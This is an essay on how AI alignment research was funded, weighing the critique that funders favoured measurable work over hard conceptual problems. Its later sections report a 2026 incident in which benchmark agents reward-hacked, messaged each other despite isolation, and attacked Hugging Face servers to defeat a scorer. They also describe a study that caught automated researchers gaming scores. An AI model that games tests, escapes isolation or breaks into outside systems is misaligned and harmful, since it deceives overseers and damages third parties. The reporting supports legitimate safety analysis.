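Comparing programs still helps, because programs with a rule that strongly suppressed conceptual work should usually have a smaller share of it in their portfolios than programs without the rule. If their share is similar or larger, the rule is unlikely to be the main cause of a low share.

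### Rules that do not match the portfolios

Grant length is the clearest example. The fund's one-year grants went mostly to conceptual researchers, while Open Philanthropy's three- to five-year university grants and five-year fellowships went mostly to machine learning. If short grants were the main obstacle to conceptual work, the pattern should be the reverse. The main exception is MIRI, whose support Open Philanthropy extended from one year to three because it had become more confident in the research.

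Grant length may still matter, because a conceptual researcher with one year of funding may choose an easier conceptual question, and the tally would not show the change.

Whether a program had an open call also explains little about the kind of research it funded. The fund and the fellowship both invited anyone eligible to apply. The fund chose mostly conceptual researchers for its technical grants, whereas none of the first 25 fellows' descriptions mentioned conceptual work. Open Philanthropy held no competition for its support of MIRI or for most of its university grants, but those two sets of grants paid for very different research.

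Requirements for deliverables don't explain the difference between the portfolios either. The Future of Life Institute asked for a yearly list of products in both of its competitions, yet it funded agent foundations in the first and Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory in the second. Open Philanthropy set no schedule of papers for its professors, yet most of them proposed work they could test on existing systems. They still faced the usual academic pressure to publish.

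Conceptual proposals fared better with less review, the opposite of what the model of noisy evaluation predicts. Open Philanthropy's most thorough review led it to offer MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had been considering. The fund's managers spent about 80 hours on a round of 23 recommendations and backed several conceptual projects partly because of conversations. They may have needed less review because they already knew the people or the subject. But the comparison also suggests that who reviews a proposal matters more than how many hours they spend on it.

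### The judges

The judges' own views of research match the portfolios better than any of the formal rules do. In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, Habryka wrote that, by his best guess, conceptual clarification was the most important type of alignment research and the type he most wanted to fund. The fund's conceptual portfolio was therefore partly deliberate. Alex Zhu, who recommended five of the seven clearly conceptual grants, relied on MIRI's researchers to assess the results.

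Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors preferred research tied to modern machine learning, and most of its university grants went to such research. By the end of 2019, it had committed $13.0 million to the six university projects and $6.9 million in general support to MIRI. If MIRI had spent all of its money on conceptual work, that work would have received 35% of the combined total. The true share could be lower, because MIRI also worked on other things, or higher, because Russell's center could also fund work on conceptual questions.

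The institute's 2015 panel had a broader membership and chose a more mixed list of grants. Conceptual work made up a smaller share of that list than of the fund's, as one would expect from a panel drawn largely from mainstream computer science.

A match between the judges' expertise and the grants doesn't show that the judges caused the pattern. A funder that already wants machine learning research will look for advisors who understand it, and applicants approach funders who seem likely to appreciate their work. Either process would produce the match even if no one rejected a good proposal.

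### Paying for finished work

Paul Christiano helped try two different rules in 2017, which makes them easier to compare. In August, *Funding for alignment research* (Christiano, 2017) offered about $120,000 to independent researchers. Christiano expected to pay $10,000 a month for one to 12 months, so the whole budget would have supported one person for a year. A first application was to be less than a page. The monthly rate was about four times that of a $30,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund spread over a year.

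In November he launched the AI Alignment Prize with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. It rewarded ideas that people had already written up and posted online. Six winners shared $15,000 in the first round. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI took the top prize for classifying the ways a measure stops tracking what it stands for once somebody tries to maximize it. Winners in later rounds included "Embedded Agency" and Alex Turner's work on impact measures.

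The best-known winners were conceptual or close to it, which fits the argument that finished conceptual work is easier to judge than a proposal for it. A classification like Garrabrant's would have made a weak application, because most of the work is finding the right categories. Once it was written, readers could see whether it helped with familiar cases.

But the prize differed from the grant programs in other ways too. Its judges belonged to the community that produced most conceptual alignment writing, and an online essay is a better format for an argument than for a large experiment. The small sums also limited who could take part. Split equally among six people, $15,000 is $2,500 each, about a week's pay at the rate Christiano had offered in August, though Garrabrant already had a salary from MIRI.

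### Naming the problems in advance

The two Future of Life Institute competitions come closest to a controlled comparison, because the institute changed the eligible topic but kept most of its other rules. Its 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, said the remaining $4 million would go to the areas that emerged as most promising. A funder guided by countable results could have followed that plan by expanding work on unfamiliar inputs and software verification, but the institute restricted the next round to AGI.

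Eight of the ten awards in 2018 were technical. Three of those eight, to Hutter, José Hernández-Orallo and James Miller, were for clearly conceptual projects, which made up 38% of the technical awards both by number and by money. If Owain Evans's study of dividing up difficult reasoning also counts as conceptual, the shares rise to 50% by number and 53% by money. The highest comparable figures for 2015 were 36% and 31%.

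The change of topic is a likely cause of the increase. But with only eight awards, one different decision would move the share by more than 12 percentage points. The applicant pool had also changed over the three years.

Open Philanthropy later used the same tool to steer research the other way. In October 2021 it invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, in four directions: measuring risks, improving how people give feedback to AI, understanding the inside of models, and making AI truthful. The awards totaled $14,459,002, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), almost as much as its four general support grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 combined.

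A researcher in agent foundations had little reason to answer that call. Even a complete record of the rejected proposals would miss the call's effect, because most of the people it excluded would never have applied. Applicants could at least see from the program's title that it was for deep learning, whereas those who answered a broad call might not learn that the reviewers preferred experiments until their proposals were rejected.

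Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research in early 2025 was wider, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas. Most of these suited experiments on language models, but the list also included some theoretical topics and work to clarify the risks. Such a list lets conceptual researchers apply without presenting their work as something else, though it doesn't guarantee them any of the money.

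The UK government's AI Security Institute gave theory a larger place in the Alignment Project, which it opened in July 2025 with about £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. The project's research agenda invites proposals from fields such as computational complexity, game theory and learning theory, where the main result is often a theorem. Selman's project on complexity theory had received $24,950 ten years earlier. Many of the Alignment Project's theorems would concern methods that developers might use on real systems, so some would fall on the border between the two categories, as Russell's framework did in 2015.

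## The streetlight critique and the replies to it

The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Some critics of AI safety research think most of the field works this way, and that funding is one reason. Their argument has four steps:

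1. Funders reward research they can evaluate.
2. Researchers who need money move toward that research.
3. People who stay on the hardest problems have little to show for it, so they leave the field or never get hired.
4. Those who remain judge one another's work by standards they share, and mistake the amount of it for progress.

In the earlier model of annual reviews, if 100 people started on fast projects and 100 on slow ones, 40 people on fast projects and 3 on slow ones would still have funding after two reviews. A newcomer would find that almost everyone in the field agreed about what productive research looks like. This would be a mistake only if the slow projects mattered more, and the model does not include the importance of projects.

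### Wentworth's two models

John Wentworth, whose theory of abstraction the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2019, published a widely discussed version of the critique, *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), in December 2024. He offered two explanations for the field's choice of problems.

In his selection model, two imaginary newcomers receive short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a machine to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep funding him. They can easily see that he is producing something,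 though it is hard to measure whether his work affects humanity's survival.

Wentworth wrote that the funders in this story might correctly see that someone like Alice had no results, so they aren't foolish. He also accepted that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones. Both of his examples began as conceptual proposals for supervising advanced AI, so his distinction between hard and easy problems differs from the one between conceptual and accident-style work.

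Wentworth's other explanation is that researchers flinch away from hard problems. Carol, also imaginary, is studying latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, leaving them unable to detect the failures they need to correct. She wonders for a moment whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by assuming the difficulty away, saying that the easier problem is a useful step, or hoping that near-term AI will solve the harder one. Most often, Wentworth thought, she doesn't ask whether her work leads to the harder problem at all, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

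If researchers flinch in this way, better grant rules would fix only part of the problem. Wentworth mainly wanted to change who enters the field. He thought the hardest problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, and he blamed effective altruism's student clubs for recruiting fairly typical science undergraduates instead. He wanted people with that ability and knowledge to form a mostly separate community. He based these views on his own experience of the field. A later reviewer of the essay said he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

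Wentworth took it as given that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. He said that a full case would run to hundreds of pages and referred readers to earlier essays. His two models therefore describe how the field could have gone wrong but do not establish that it did.

### Plans that miss the hard part

In one of those earlier essays, from 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend rapidly to new kinds of tasks, and that its good behavior will not extend with them. He called this the sharp left turn. He compared it to human evolution, in which natural selection favored reproduction but the resulting humans invented birth control.

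Soares reviewed about a dozen plans, asking whether each would help keep a system directed at its intended goal through such a change. One plan was to train AI to be truthful, so that people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. He replied that nobody knew how to make a system keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as producing as much diamond as possible, after its abilities had grown in this way. Truth is harder to define than diamond, so he thought the plan assumed a solution to the hardest part. Another plan was to divide AI into narrow services that could not be dangerous on their own. He expected these to be too weak to matter, unless one of them contained a general AI, which would have the original problem. He predicted "death by problem not assailed", meaning that humanity would fail mostly for lack of trying.

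Soares wrote most of the other side's replies himself and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. His ranking also assumes a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities improve quickly and its good behavior doesn't keep up. A reader who expects the two to improve together will rate several of the plans much higher.

Soares's standard for a worthwhile project is useful even to someone who rejects the forecast. He praised Wentworth's work on abstraction because it would solve a large part of the problem if it succeeded, although he expected it to fail. He said he would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated projects of this kind. If each project had an independent 1% chance of success, five projects would give about a 5% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred would give about 63%. A funder could therefore sensibly back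 many projects it expected to fail, but only if each had a real chance and they did not all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### Legible problems and early deployment

In November 2025, Wei Dai, who has spent years trying to draw attention to neglected AI risks, argued that some work on easily understood problems could do harm. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved. Solving the legible problems removes their reason to wait, even though the illegible problems remain.

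Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems in five years and the illegible ones in eight, and companies will release advanced AI as soon as the legible ones are solved. The world is then exposed to the illegible problems for three years. If more people work on the legible problems and solve them a year sooner, that exposure grows to four years. But if companies will release the AI in three years regardless, the extra work cuts exposure to the legible problems from two years to one.

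The argument therefore depends on whether leaders hold back when they can see an unsolved problem. One reader of Dai's essay doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

Dai said only briefly that problems leaders can't understand are also more likely to be obscure to funders and researchers, and hence neglected. He offered no data on grants. His remedy was to make illegible problems legible, which he considered almost as good as solving them. He gave examples a few days later in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research, and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. The skeptical reader suspected that many neglected problems were neglected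 for good reason.

Dai also summarized a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who had worked on training AI systems with human feedback. It holds that aligning current models may be a prerequisite for aligning more capable ones, because it builds the necessary knowledge and skills. If so, working on a legible problem can be the fastest way to make progress on an illegible one. Wentworth, replying to Dai, distrusted arguments against doing plainly useful work because other people might respond to it badly, but he thought that progress on a visible problem often made a hidden one worse. His main example was also training with human feedback, which can teach a system to satisfy its raters whether or not its answers are right.

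### Funders, companies and researchers

These criticisms concern three groups of people and call for different remedies.

| Group | Complaint | What might help if the complaint is right |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | They keep paying people who have visible results and overlook work whose value is hard to see | Longer support, reviewers with different training, prizes for finished conceptual work |
| AI companies | Their leaders adopt whichever view of safety lets them keep building | Regulation, research money from outside the companies |
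| Researchers | They turn away from problems on which they can see no starting point | Recruits with more technical training, communities that value attempts at hard problems |

Wentworth illustrated the complaint about companies with an example that involves no grant-makers. An imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build AGI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two experts. One thinks racing is incompatible with safety, and the other has a view that could just about be read as allowing racing. Sam adopts a version of the second view, which becomes the basis of the company's safety research.

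Only the complaint about funders bears directly on the grants of 2015 to 2019. The other two problems could have arisen even if every funder had chosen perfectly. Soares and Wentworth were also describing the field in 2022 and 2024, after the companies' own safety teams had become an important source of jobs and ideas.

### What feedback is worth

The best reply to the claim that funders reward what they can evaluate is that evaluation also lets researchers find out when they are wrong. A theorist can spend years on an elegant idea without learning that it does not apply to any real machine. One researcher who disagrees with much of mainstream alignment work made this point in its favor. Turning an idea into an experiment persuades other people and is also one of the main ways to check one's own thinking.

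Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion after years of theoretical work. His proposal about off switches, which Yudkowsky had praised in 2016 as a lot of progress, had failed. By 2022 he thought philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could, at least for a time, on the question of how to extend a machine's goals to new situations. Soares quoted his account of an experiment with an image classifier. The classifier learns from pictures of faces on which the written word always matches the expression, and is then shown a smiling face labeled "SAD". Either the expression or the word could fit its earlier training, so a good system should notice the ambiguity and ask a person which one was intended.

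Soares thought this was worth building but did not see how it would make a very capable system care about the answer. His colleague Rob Bensinger said that making an image classifier cautious and making AGI safe were different problems, like building a safe elevator and building a safe bridge. Armstrong's collaborator Rebecca Gorman replied that they had to scale the problem down to something researchers could study before AGI arrived. Both sides accept that the experiment gives reliable feedback about classifiers, but they disagree about how much of that feedback will apply to systems that nobody can yet test.

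The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to address this difficulty in a 2023 essay. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, and that OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members. He agreed with the critics that hardly anyone was working on the core difficulty, which he thought was supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. But he blamed abstract theory as much as easy experiments. He doubted that decision theory or intricate mathematical proofs would align deep learning systems, because deep learning had advanced mostly through trial and error.

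Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to use conceptual reasoning to find methods that might still work on superhuman systems, then test those methods on existing models. His example was a technique that detects whether a model is being honest but doesn't rely on people to judge its answers. People can't reliably judge superhuman work, so a method that doesn't need their judgments is more likely to keep working. He compared existing efforts to giving a few laboratories small grants for basic vaccine research, and called for projects costing billions of dollars.

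This proposal avoids the simplest version of the streetlight critique, because researchers use the conceptual step to decide which experiments are worth running. Soares had already given the main counterargument in 2022. He did not expect current systems to provide much more warning of the hardest problems than they already had, so researchers who waited for experiments to reveal those problems could wait too long. One of Aschenbrenner's readers objected that people's values conflict too much for any system to align with all of them, and that talk of a technical solution encourages companies to keep going. Another replied that aligning a superintelligence with almost any ordinary person would still be acceptable.

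### Whether researchers follow the money

The most direct testimony for the second step comes from the discussion of Wentworth's essay. One participant recalled that people had been more honest about their choices five years earlier, around 2019. By this account, they said more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else and see whether they could get funding because it was vaguely related to AI safety.

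This account is close to what one would expect if the critique were correct, and it covers the right period. But it is one person's memory of unnamed colleagues. It also includes people who found the problems too hard as well as people who needed money, so a funder who offered them unlimited time might have received the same applications.

Other participants gave conflicting impressions of the field in 2024. One, who had met 100 to 200 people working mainly on AI safety, thought the vast majority were doing tractable, legible or comfortable things. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked helpful for the main problem. He added that if their work obviously could not help, they would want to know and would have noticed. Neither had a random sample, and their impressions may have differed simply because they knew different people.

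The best reply is that choosing a tractable problem is often good judgment. A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay wrote that much of what he called streetlighting was correct prioritization, but accepted that streetlighting was sometimes a real problem. If solving a central problem would be worth 1,000 units and a researcher has a one in 10,000 chance of solving it, the attempt is worth 0.1 units on average. A modest project worth 1 unit with a 50% chance of success is then five times as good. The comparison reverses if the chance of solving the central problem is one in 1,000. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much confidence, so two careful people could make opposite choices without either of them avoiding the central problem out of discomfort.

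### What conceptual work did with its money

The third step in the critique is that people working on the hardest problems leave or never get hired. MIRI is a counterexample, because Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. A defender of the funders can say that conceptual work was funded but produced little that anyone used in building AI systems.

Soares supplied some of the best evidence for this reply. He thought research like MIRI's was aimed at the hard problems, but that at the previous decade's pace it would take about a century to understand minds well enough to align them. However, he estimated that only three to six people were trying that sort of research, and he wondered what fifty could do. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, fifty would finish in 6 to 12 years. Research rarely works like that, and the next forty-four people might be less suited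 to the work than the first six. Soares hoped only that one of the fifty might make a discovery that opened up the rest of the problem.

The figure of a century is also a guess about a goal that nobody has reached, so it can't show whether more funding would have been well spent. Slow progress could mean that the approach is hopeless or that hardly anyone has tried it.

The reply is stronger against agent foundations than against conceptual work in general. Engineers don't use logical induction, but conceptual arguments helped define several problems that experimenters later studied, including corrigibility and impact measures. Aschenbrenner, who was very skeptical of MIRI's approach, credited Christiano with two useful conceptual contributions, eliciting latent knowledge and building up human supervision in stages. Such ideas can go unnoticed once they succeed, because later researchers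 report their experiments and take the definition of the problem for granted.

### Mistaking output for progress

The AI researcher Leo Gao disputed the fourth step, arguing that a field can produce mostly worthless work and still advance quickly. He estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for building AGI, yet AI had kept improving at an alarming rate. Critics therefore can't infer that alignment research is failing from the amount of poor work or from the incentives that produce it.

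Gao also drew on capability research, the work of making AI systems more able, to argue that progress on a hard problem may not look like progress on its hardest part. Many language specialists had insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of a text and that real intelligence needed something deeper. They had good reasons, since early networks failed at simple reasoning. But approaches that aimed at intelligence more directly did no better, and neural networks overtook them.

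Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that the most popular work in alignment was poor too, so the field was spreading the wrong ideas. He proposed asking whether a result would still matter once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and many other things had changed. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in capability research as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper showing that language models improve predictably as they grow.

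This history supports Gao's warning against waiting for a deeper theory, but it doesn't support funding whatever most researchers currently favor. A grant-maker who followed academic opinion in 2019 would have passed over the approach that succeeded. The comparison with safety research is imperfect, because people could see that larger language models wrote better text, which eventually settled the argument. A safety method that works on today's systems could fail on a more capable one, and the failure might come too late to correct.

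Gao and Wentworth both saw promise in interpretability. Gao thought it might turn out to be a real step toward alignment. Wentworth said it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems, given about ten times as much time as the field seemed to have. Soares also endorsed it, though he thought researchers were aiming too low. Open Philanthropy funded interpretability as part of its university program. The research is largely experimental, so at least Wentworth and Soares don't object to experiments as such. Gao also defended research on robust reward models and on supervising capable systems, but Wentworth thought such work was basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people.

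Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel objected to this kind of dismissal, though he shared some of Wentworth's concerns. He too had received a Long-Term Future Fund grant for conceptual work in 2019, and he had helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth cited as a good example. He praised research on debate and on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. He thought frightening demonstrations of AI misbehavior had probably influenced policy more than any long conceptual essay. He also feared contempt for mainstream research would make it harder to win support for theory.

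Gietelink Oldenziel still considered theory neglected, tractable and possibly crucial. One of his readers argued that experimental work is valuable, but so many people already do it that one more theorist would probably add more than one more experimentalist. This version of the critique can be right even if most alignment research is useful, but it requires evidence that the additional theorist would be good, and Open Philanthropy had difficulty with this in 2016.

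### Reward hacking in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how much harm one of the accident-style problems from 2016 could cause. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could break into computer systems. Copies of the models worked as independent agents, and each had to exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a secret string, or flag, as proof.

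According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and at least some of them may be impossible. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so each was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one of the other tasks. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for another way to get a passing score.

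METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service for installing software. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

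Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they believed the automated scorer would also read their records and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat.

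This is the same basic failure as the cleaning robot that blocks its camera, but in much more capable machines. OpenAI's training had also reinforced it. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that in one of the relevant training runs, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as the run went on.

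Defenders of early funding for accident-style problems can fairly say that reward hacking, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rightly listed in 2016, was a serious problem. It has since appeared outside video games and toy robots. Ordinary engineering also seems to help. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software used in its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. But OpenAI ran those tests itself, after the incident, and has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

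The critics can fairly say that a decade of attention had not solved the problem at one of the companies that knew it best. They can also question whether badly designed scores are the only cause. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already found that models cheated even though they knew users did not want them to. A better score would not by itself make such a system care about what people want, which is the central question of alignment. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", or solvable with ordinary methods.

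The incident does not confirm Soares's sharp left turn, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about their plans to deceive, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers as well as automated graders. The incident fits somewhat better with the older conceptual argument that machines with different goals will seek similar means, since agents with different tasks all sought access, information and control over their own records. But the agents also shared the goal of passing the same scorer, so this is a weak test of that argument. Tighter network controls might have stopped the attack, while agent foundations offered no ready tool for preventing it.

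The OpenAI incident also counts against Dai's assumption that leaders hold back when they can understand a problem. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and responders traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network. According to Axios, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Those staff were not the company's leaders, and OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages. Still, people at a company can know about a problem and not stop work because of it.

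Outsiders know less about what caused the attack than about the attack itself. Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked the independent researchers to look only at a few days in July, which left out the earlier training. METR says the official review period was slightly wider, starting on June 26, but it reviewed almost nothing from before July 7. It also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis. The account of how training encouraged the behavior therefore comes only from OpenAI.

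### Automated researchers and measurable failures

A study from the same month suggests that AI systems can now do some of the research that accident-style grants once paid people to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a team including two researchers affiliated with Anthropic chose ten failures with public benchmarks. The failures included reward hacking, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model, and sharing the results.

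The team scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model started at 60% on a benchmark and reached 80%, the method had closed half the gap. The team then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. With two benchmarks, closing half of both gaps would score 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other would score 0.3. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero.

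For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When another AI system questioned the models over several turns, these methods reduced the failure in almost every comparison. The improvement did not carry over like this when the agents worked with only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

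That comparison favored the machines. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance.

Defenders of tractable research can claim that measurement made the agents' work possible. The agents needed benchmarks, which people had spent years building. The study also gives some support to the hope that near-term AI will help align its successors, which Wentworth treated as one of Carol's excuses. In an early test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared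 with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The critics can point to limits that Chen and colleagues state themselves. The results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and the team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper gives eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's and Carol's problem, as an example of research that is hard to supervise. Reward hacking shows how much a benchmark can differ from the real problem. The agents reduced it in a model with about two billion parameters, a month after reward hacking had led much more capable models to attack Hugging Face.

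The study also gives philanthropists in 2026 less reason to fund people to improve a measurable score when software can improve it for much less money. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Running five agents for 48 hours would therefore cost at most $960, not counting the computer time for training or the work of building the benchmarks.

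That was not true in 2015, so it can't show that the early funders chose badly. But it does increase the value of identifying failures that nobody can measure yet and turning them into tests. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first obstacle to their approach, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve. Deciding what such a test should measure is partly conceptual work, and a funder would still have to judge the proposal before the test existed.
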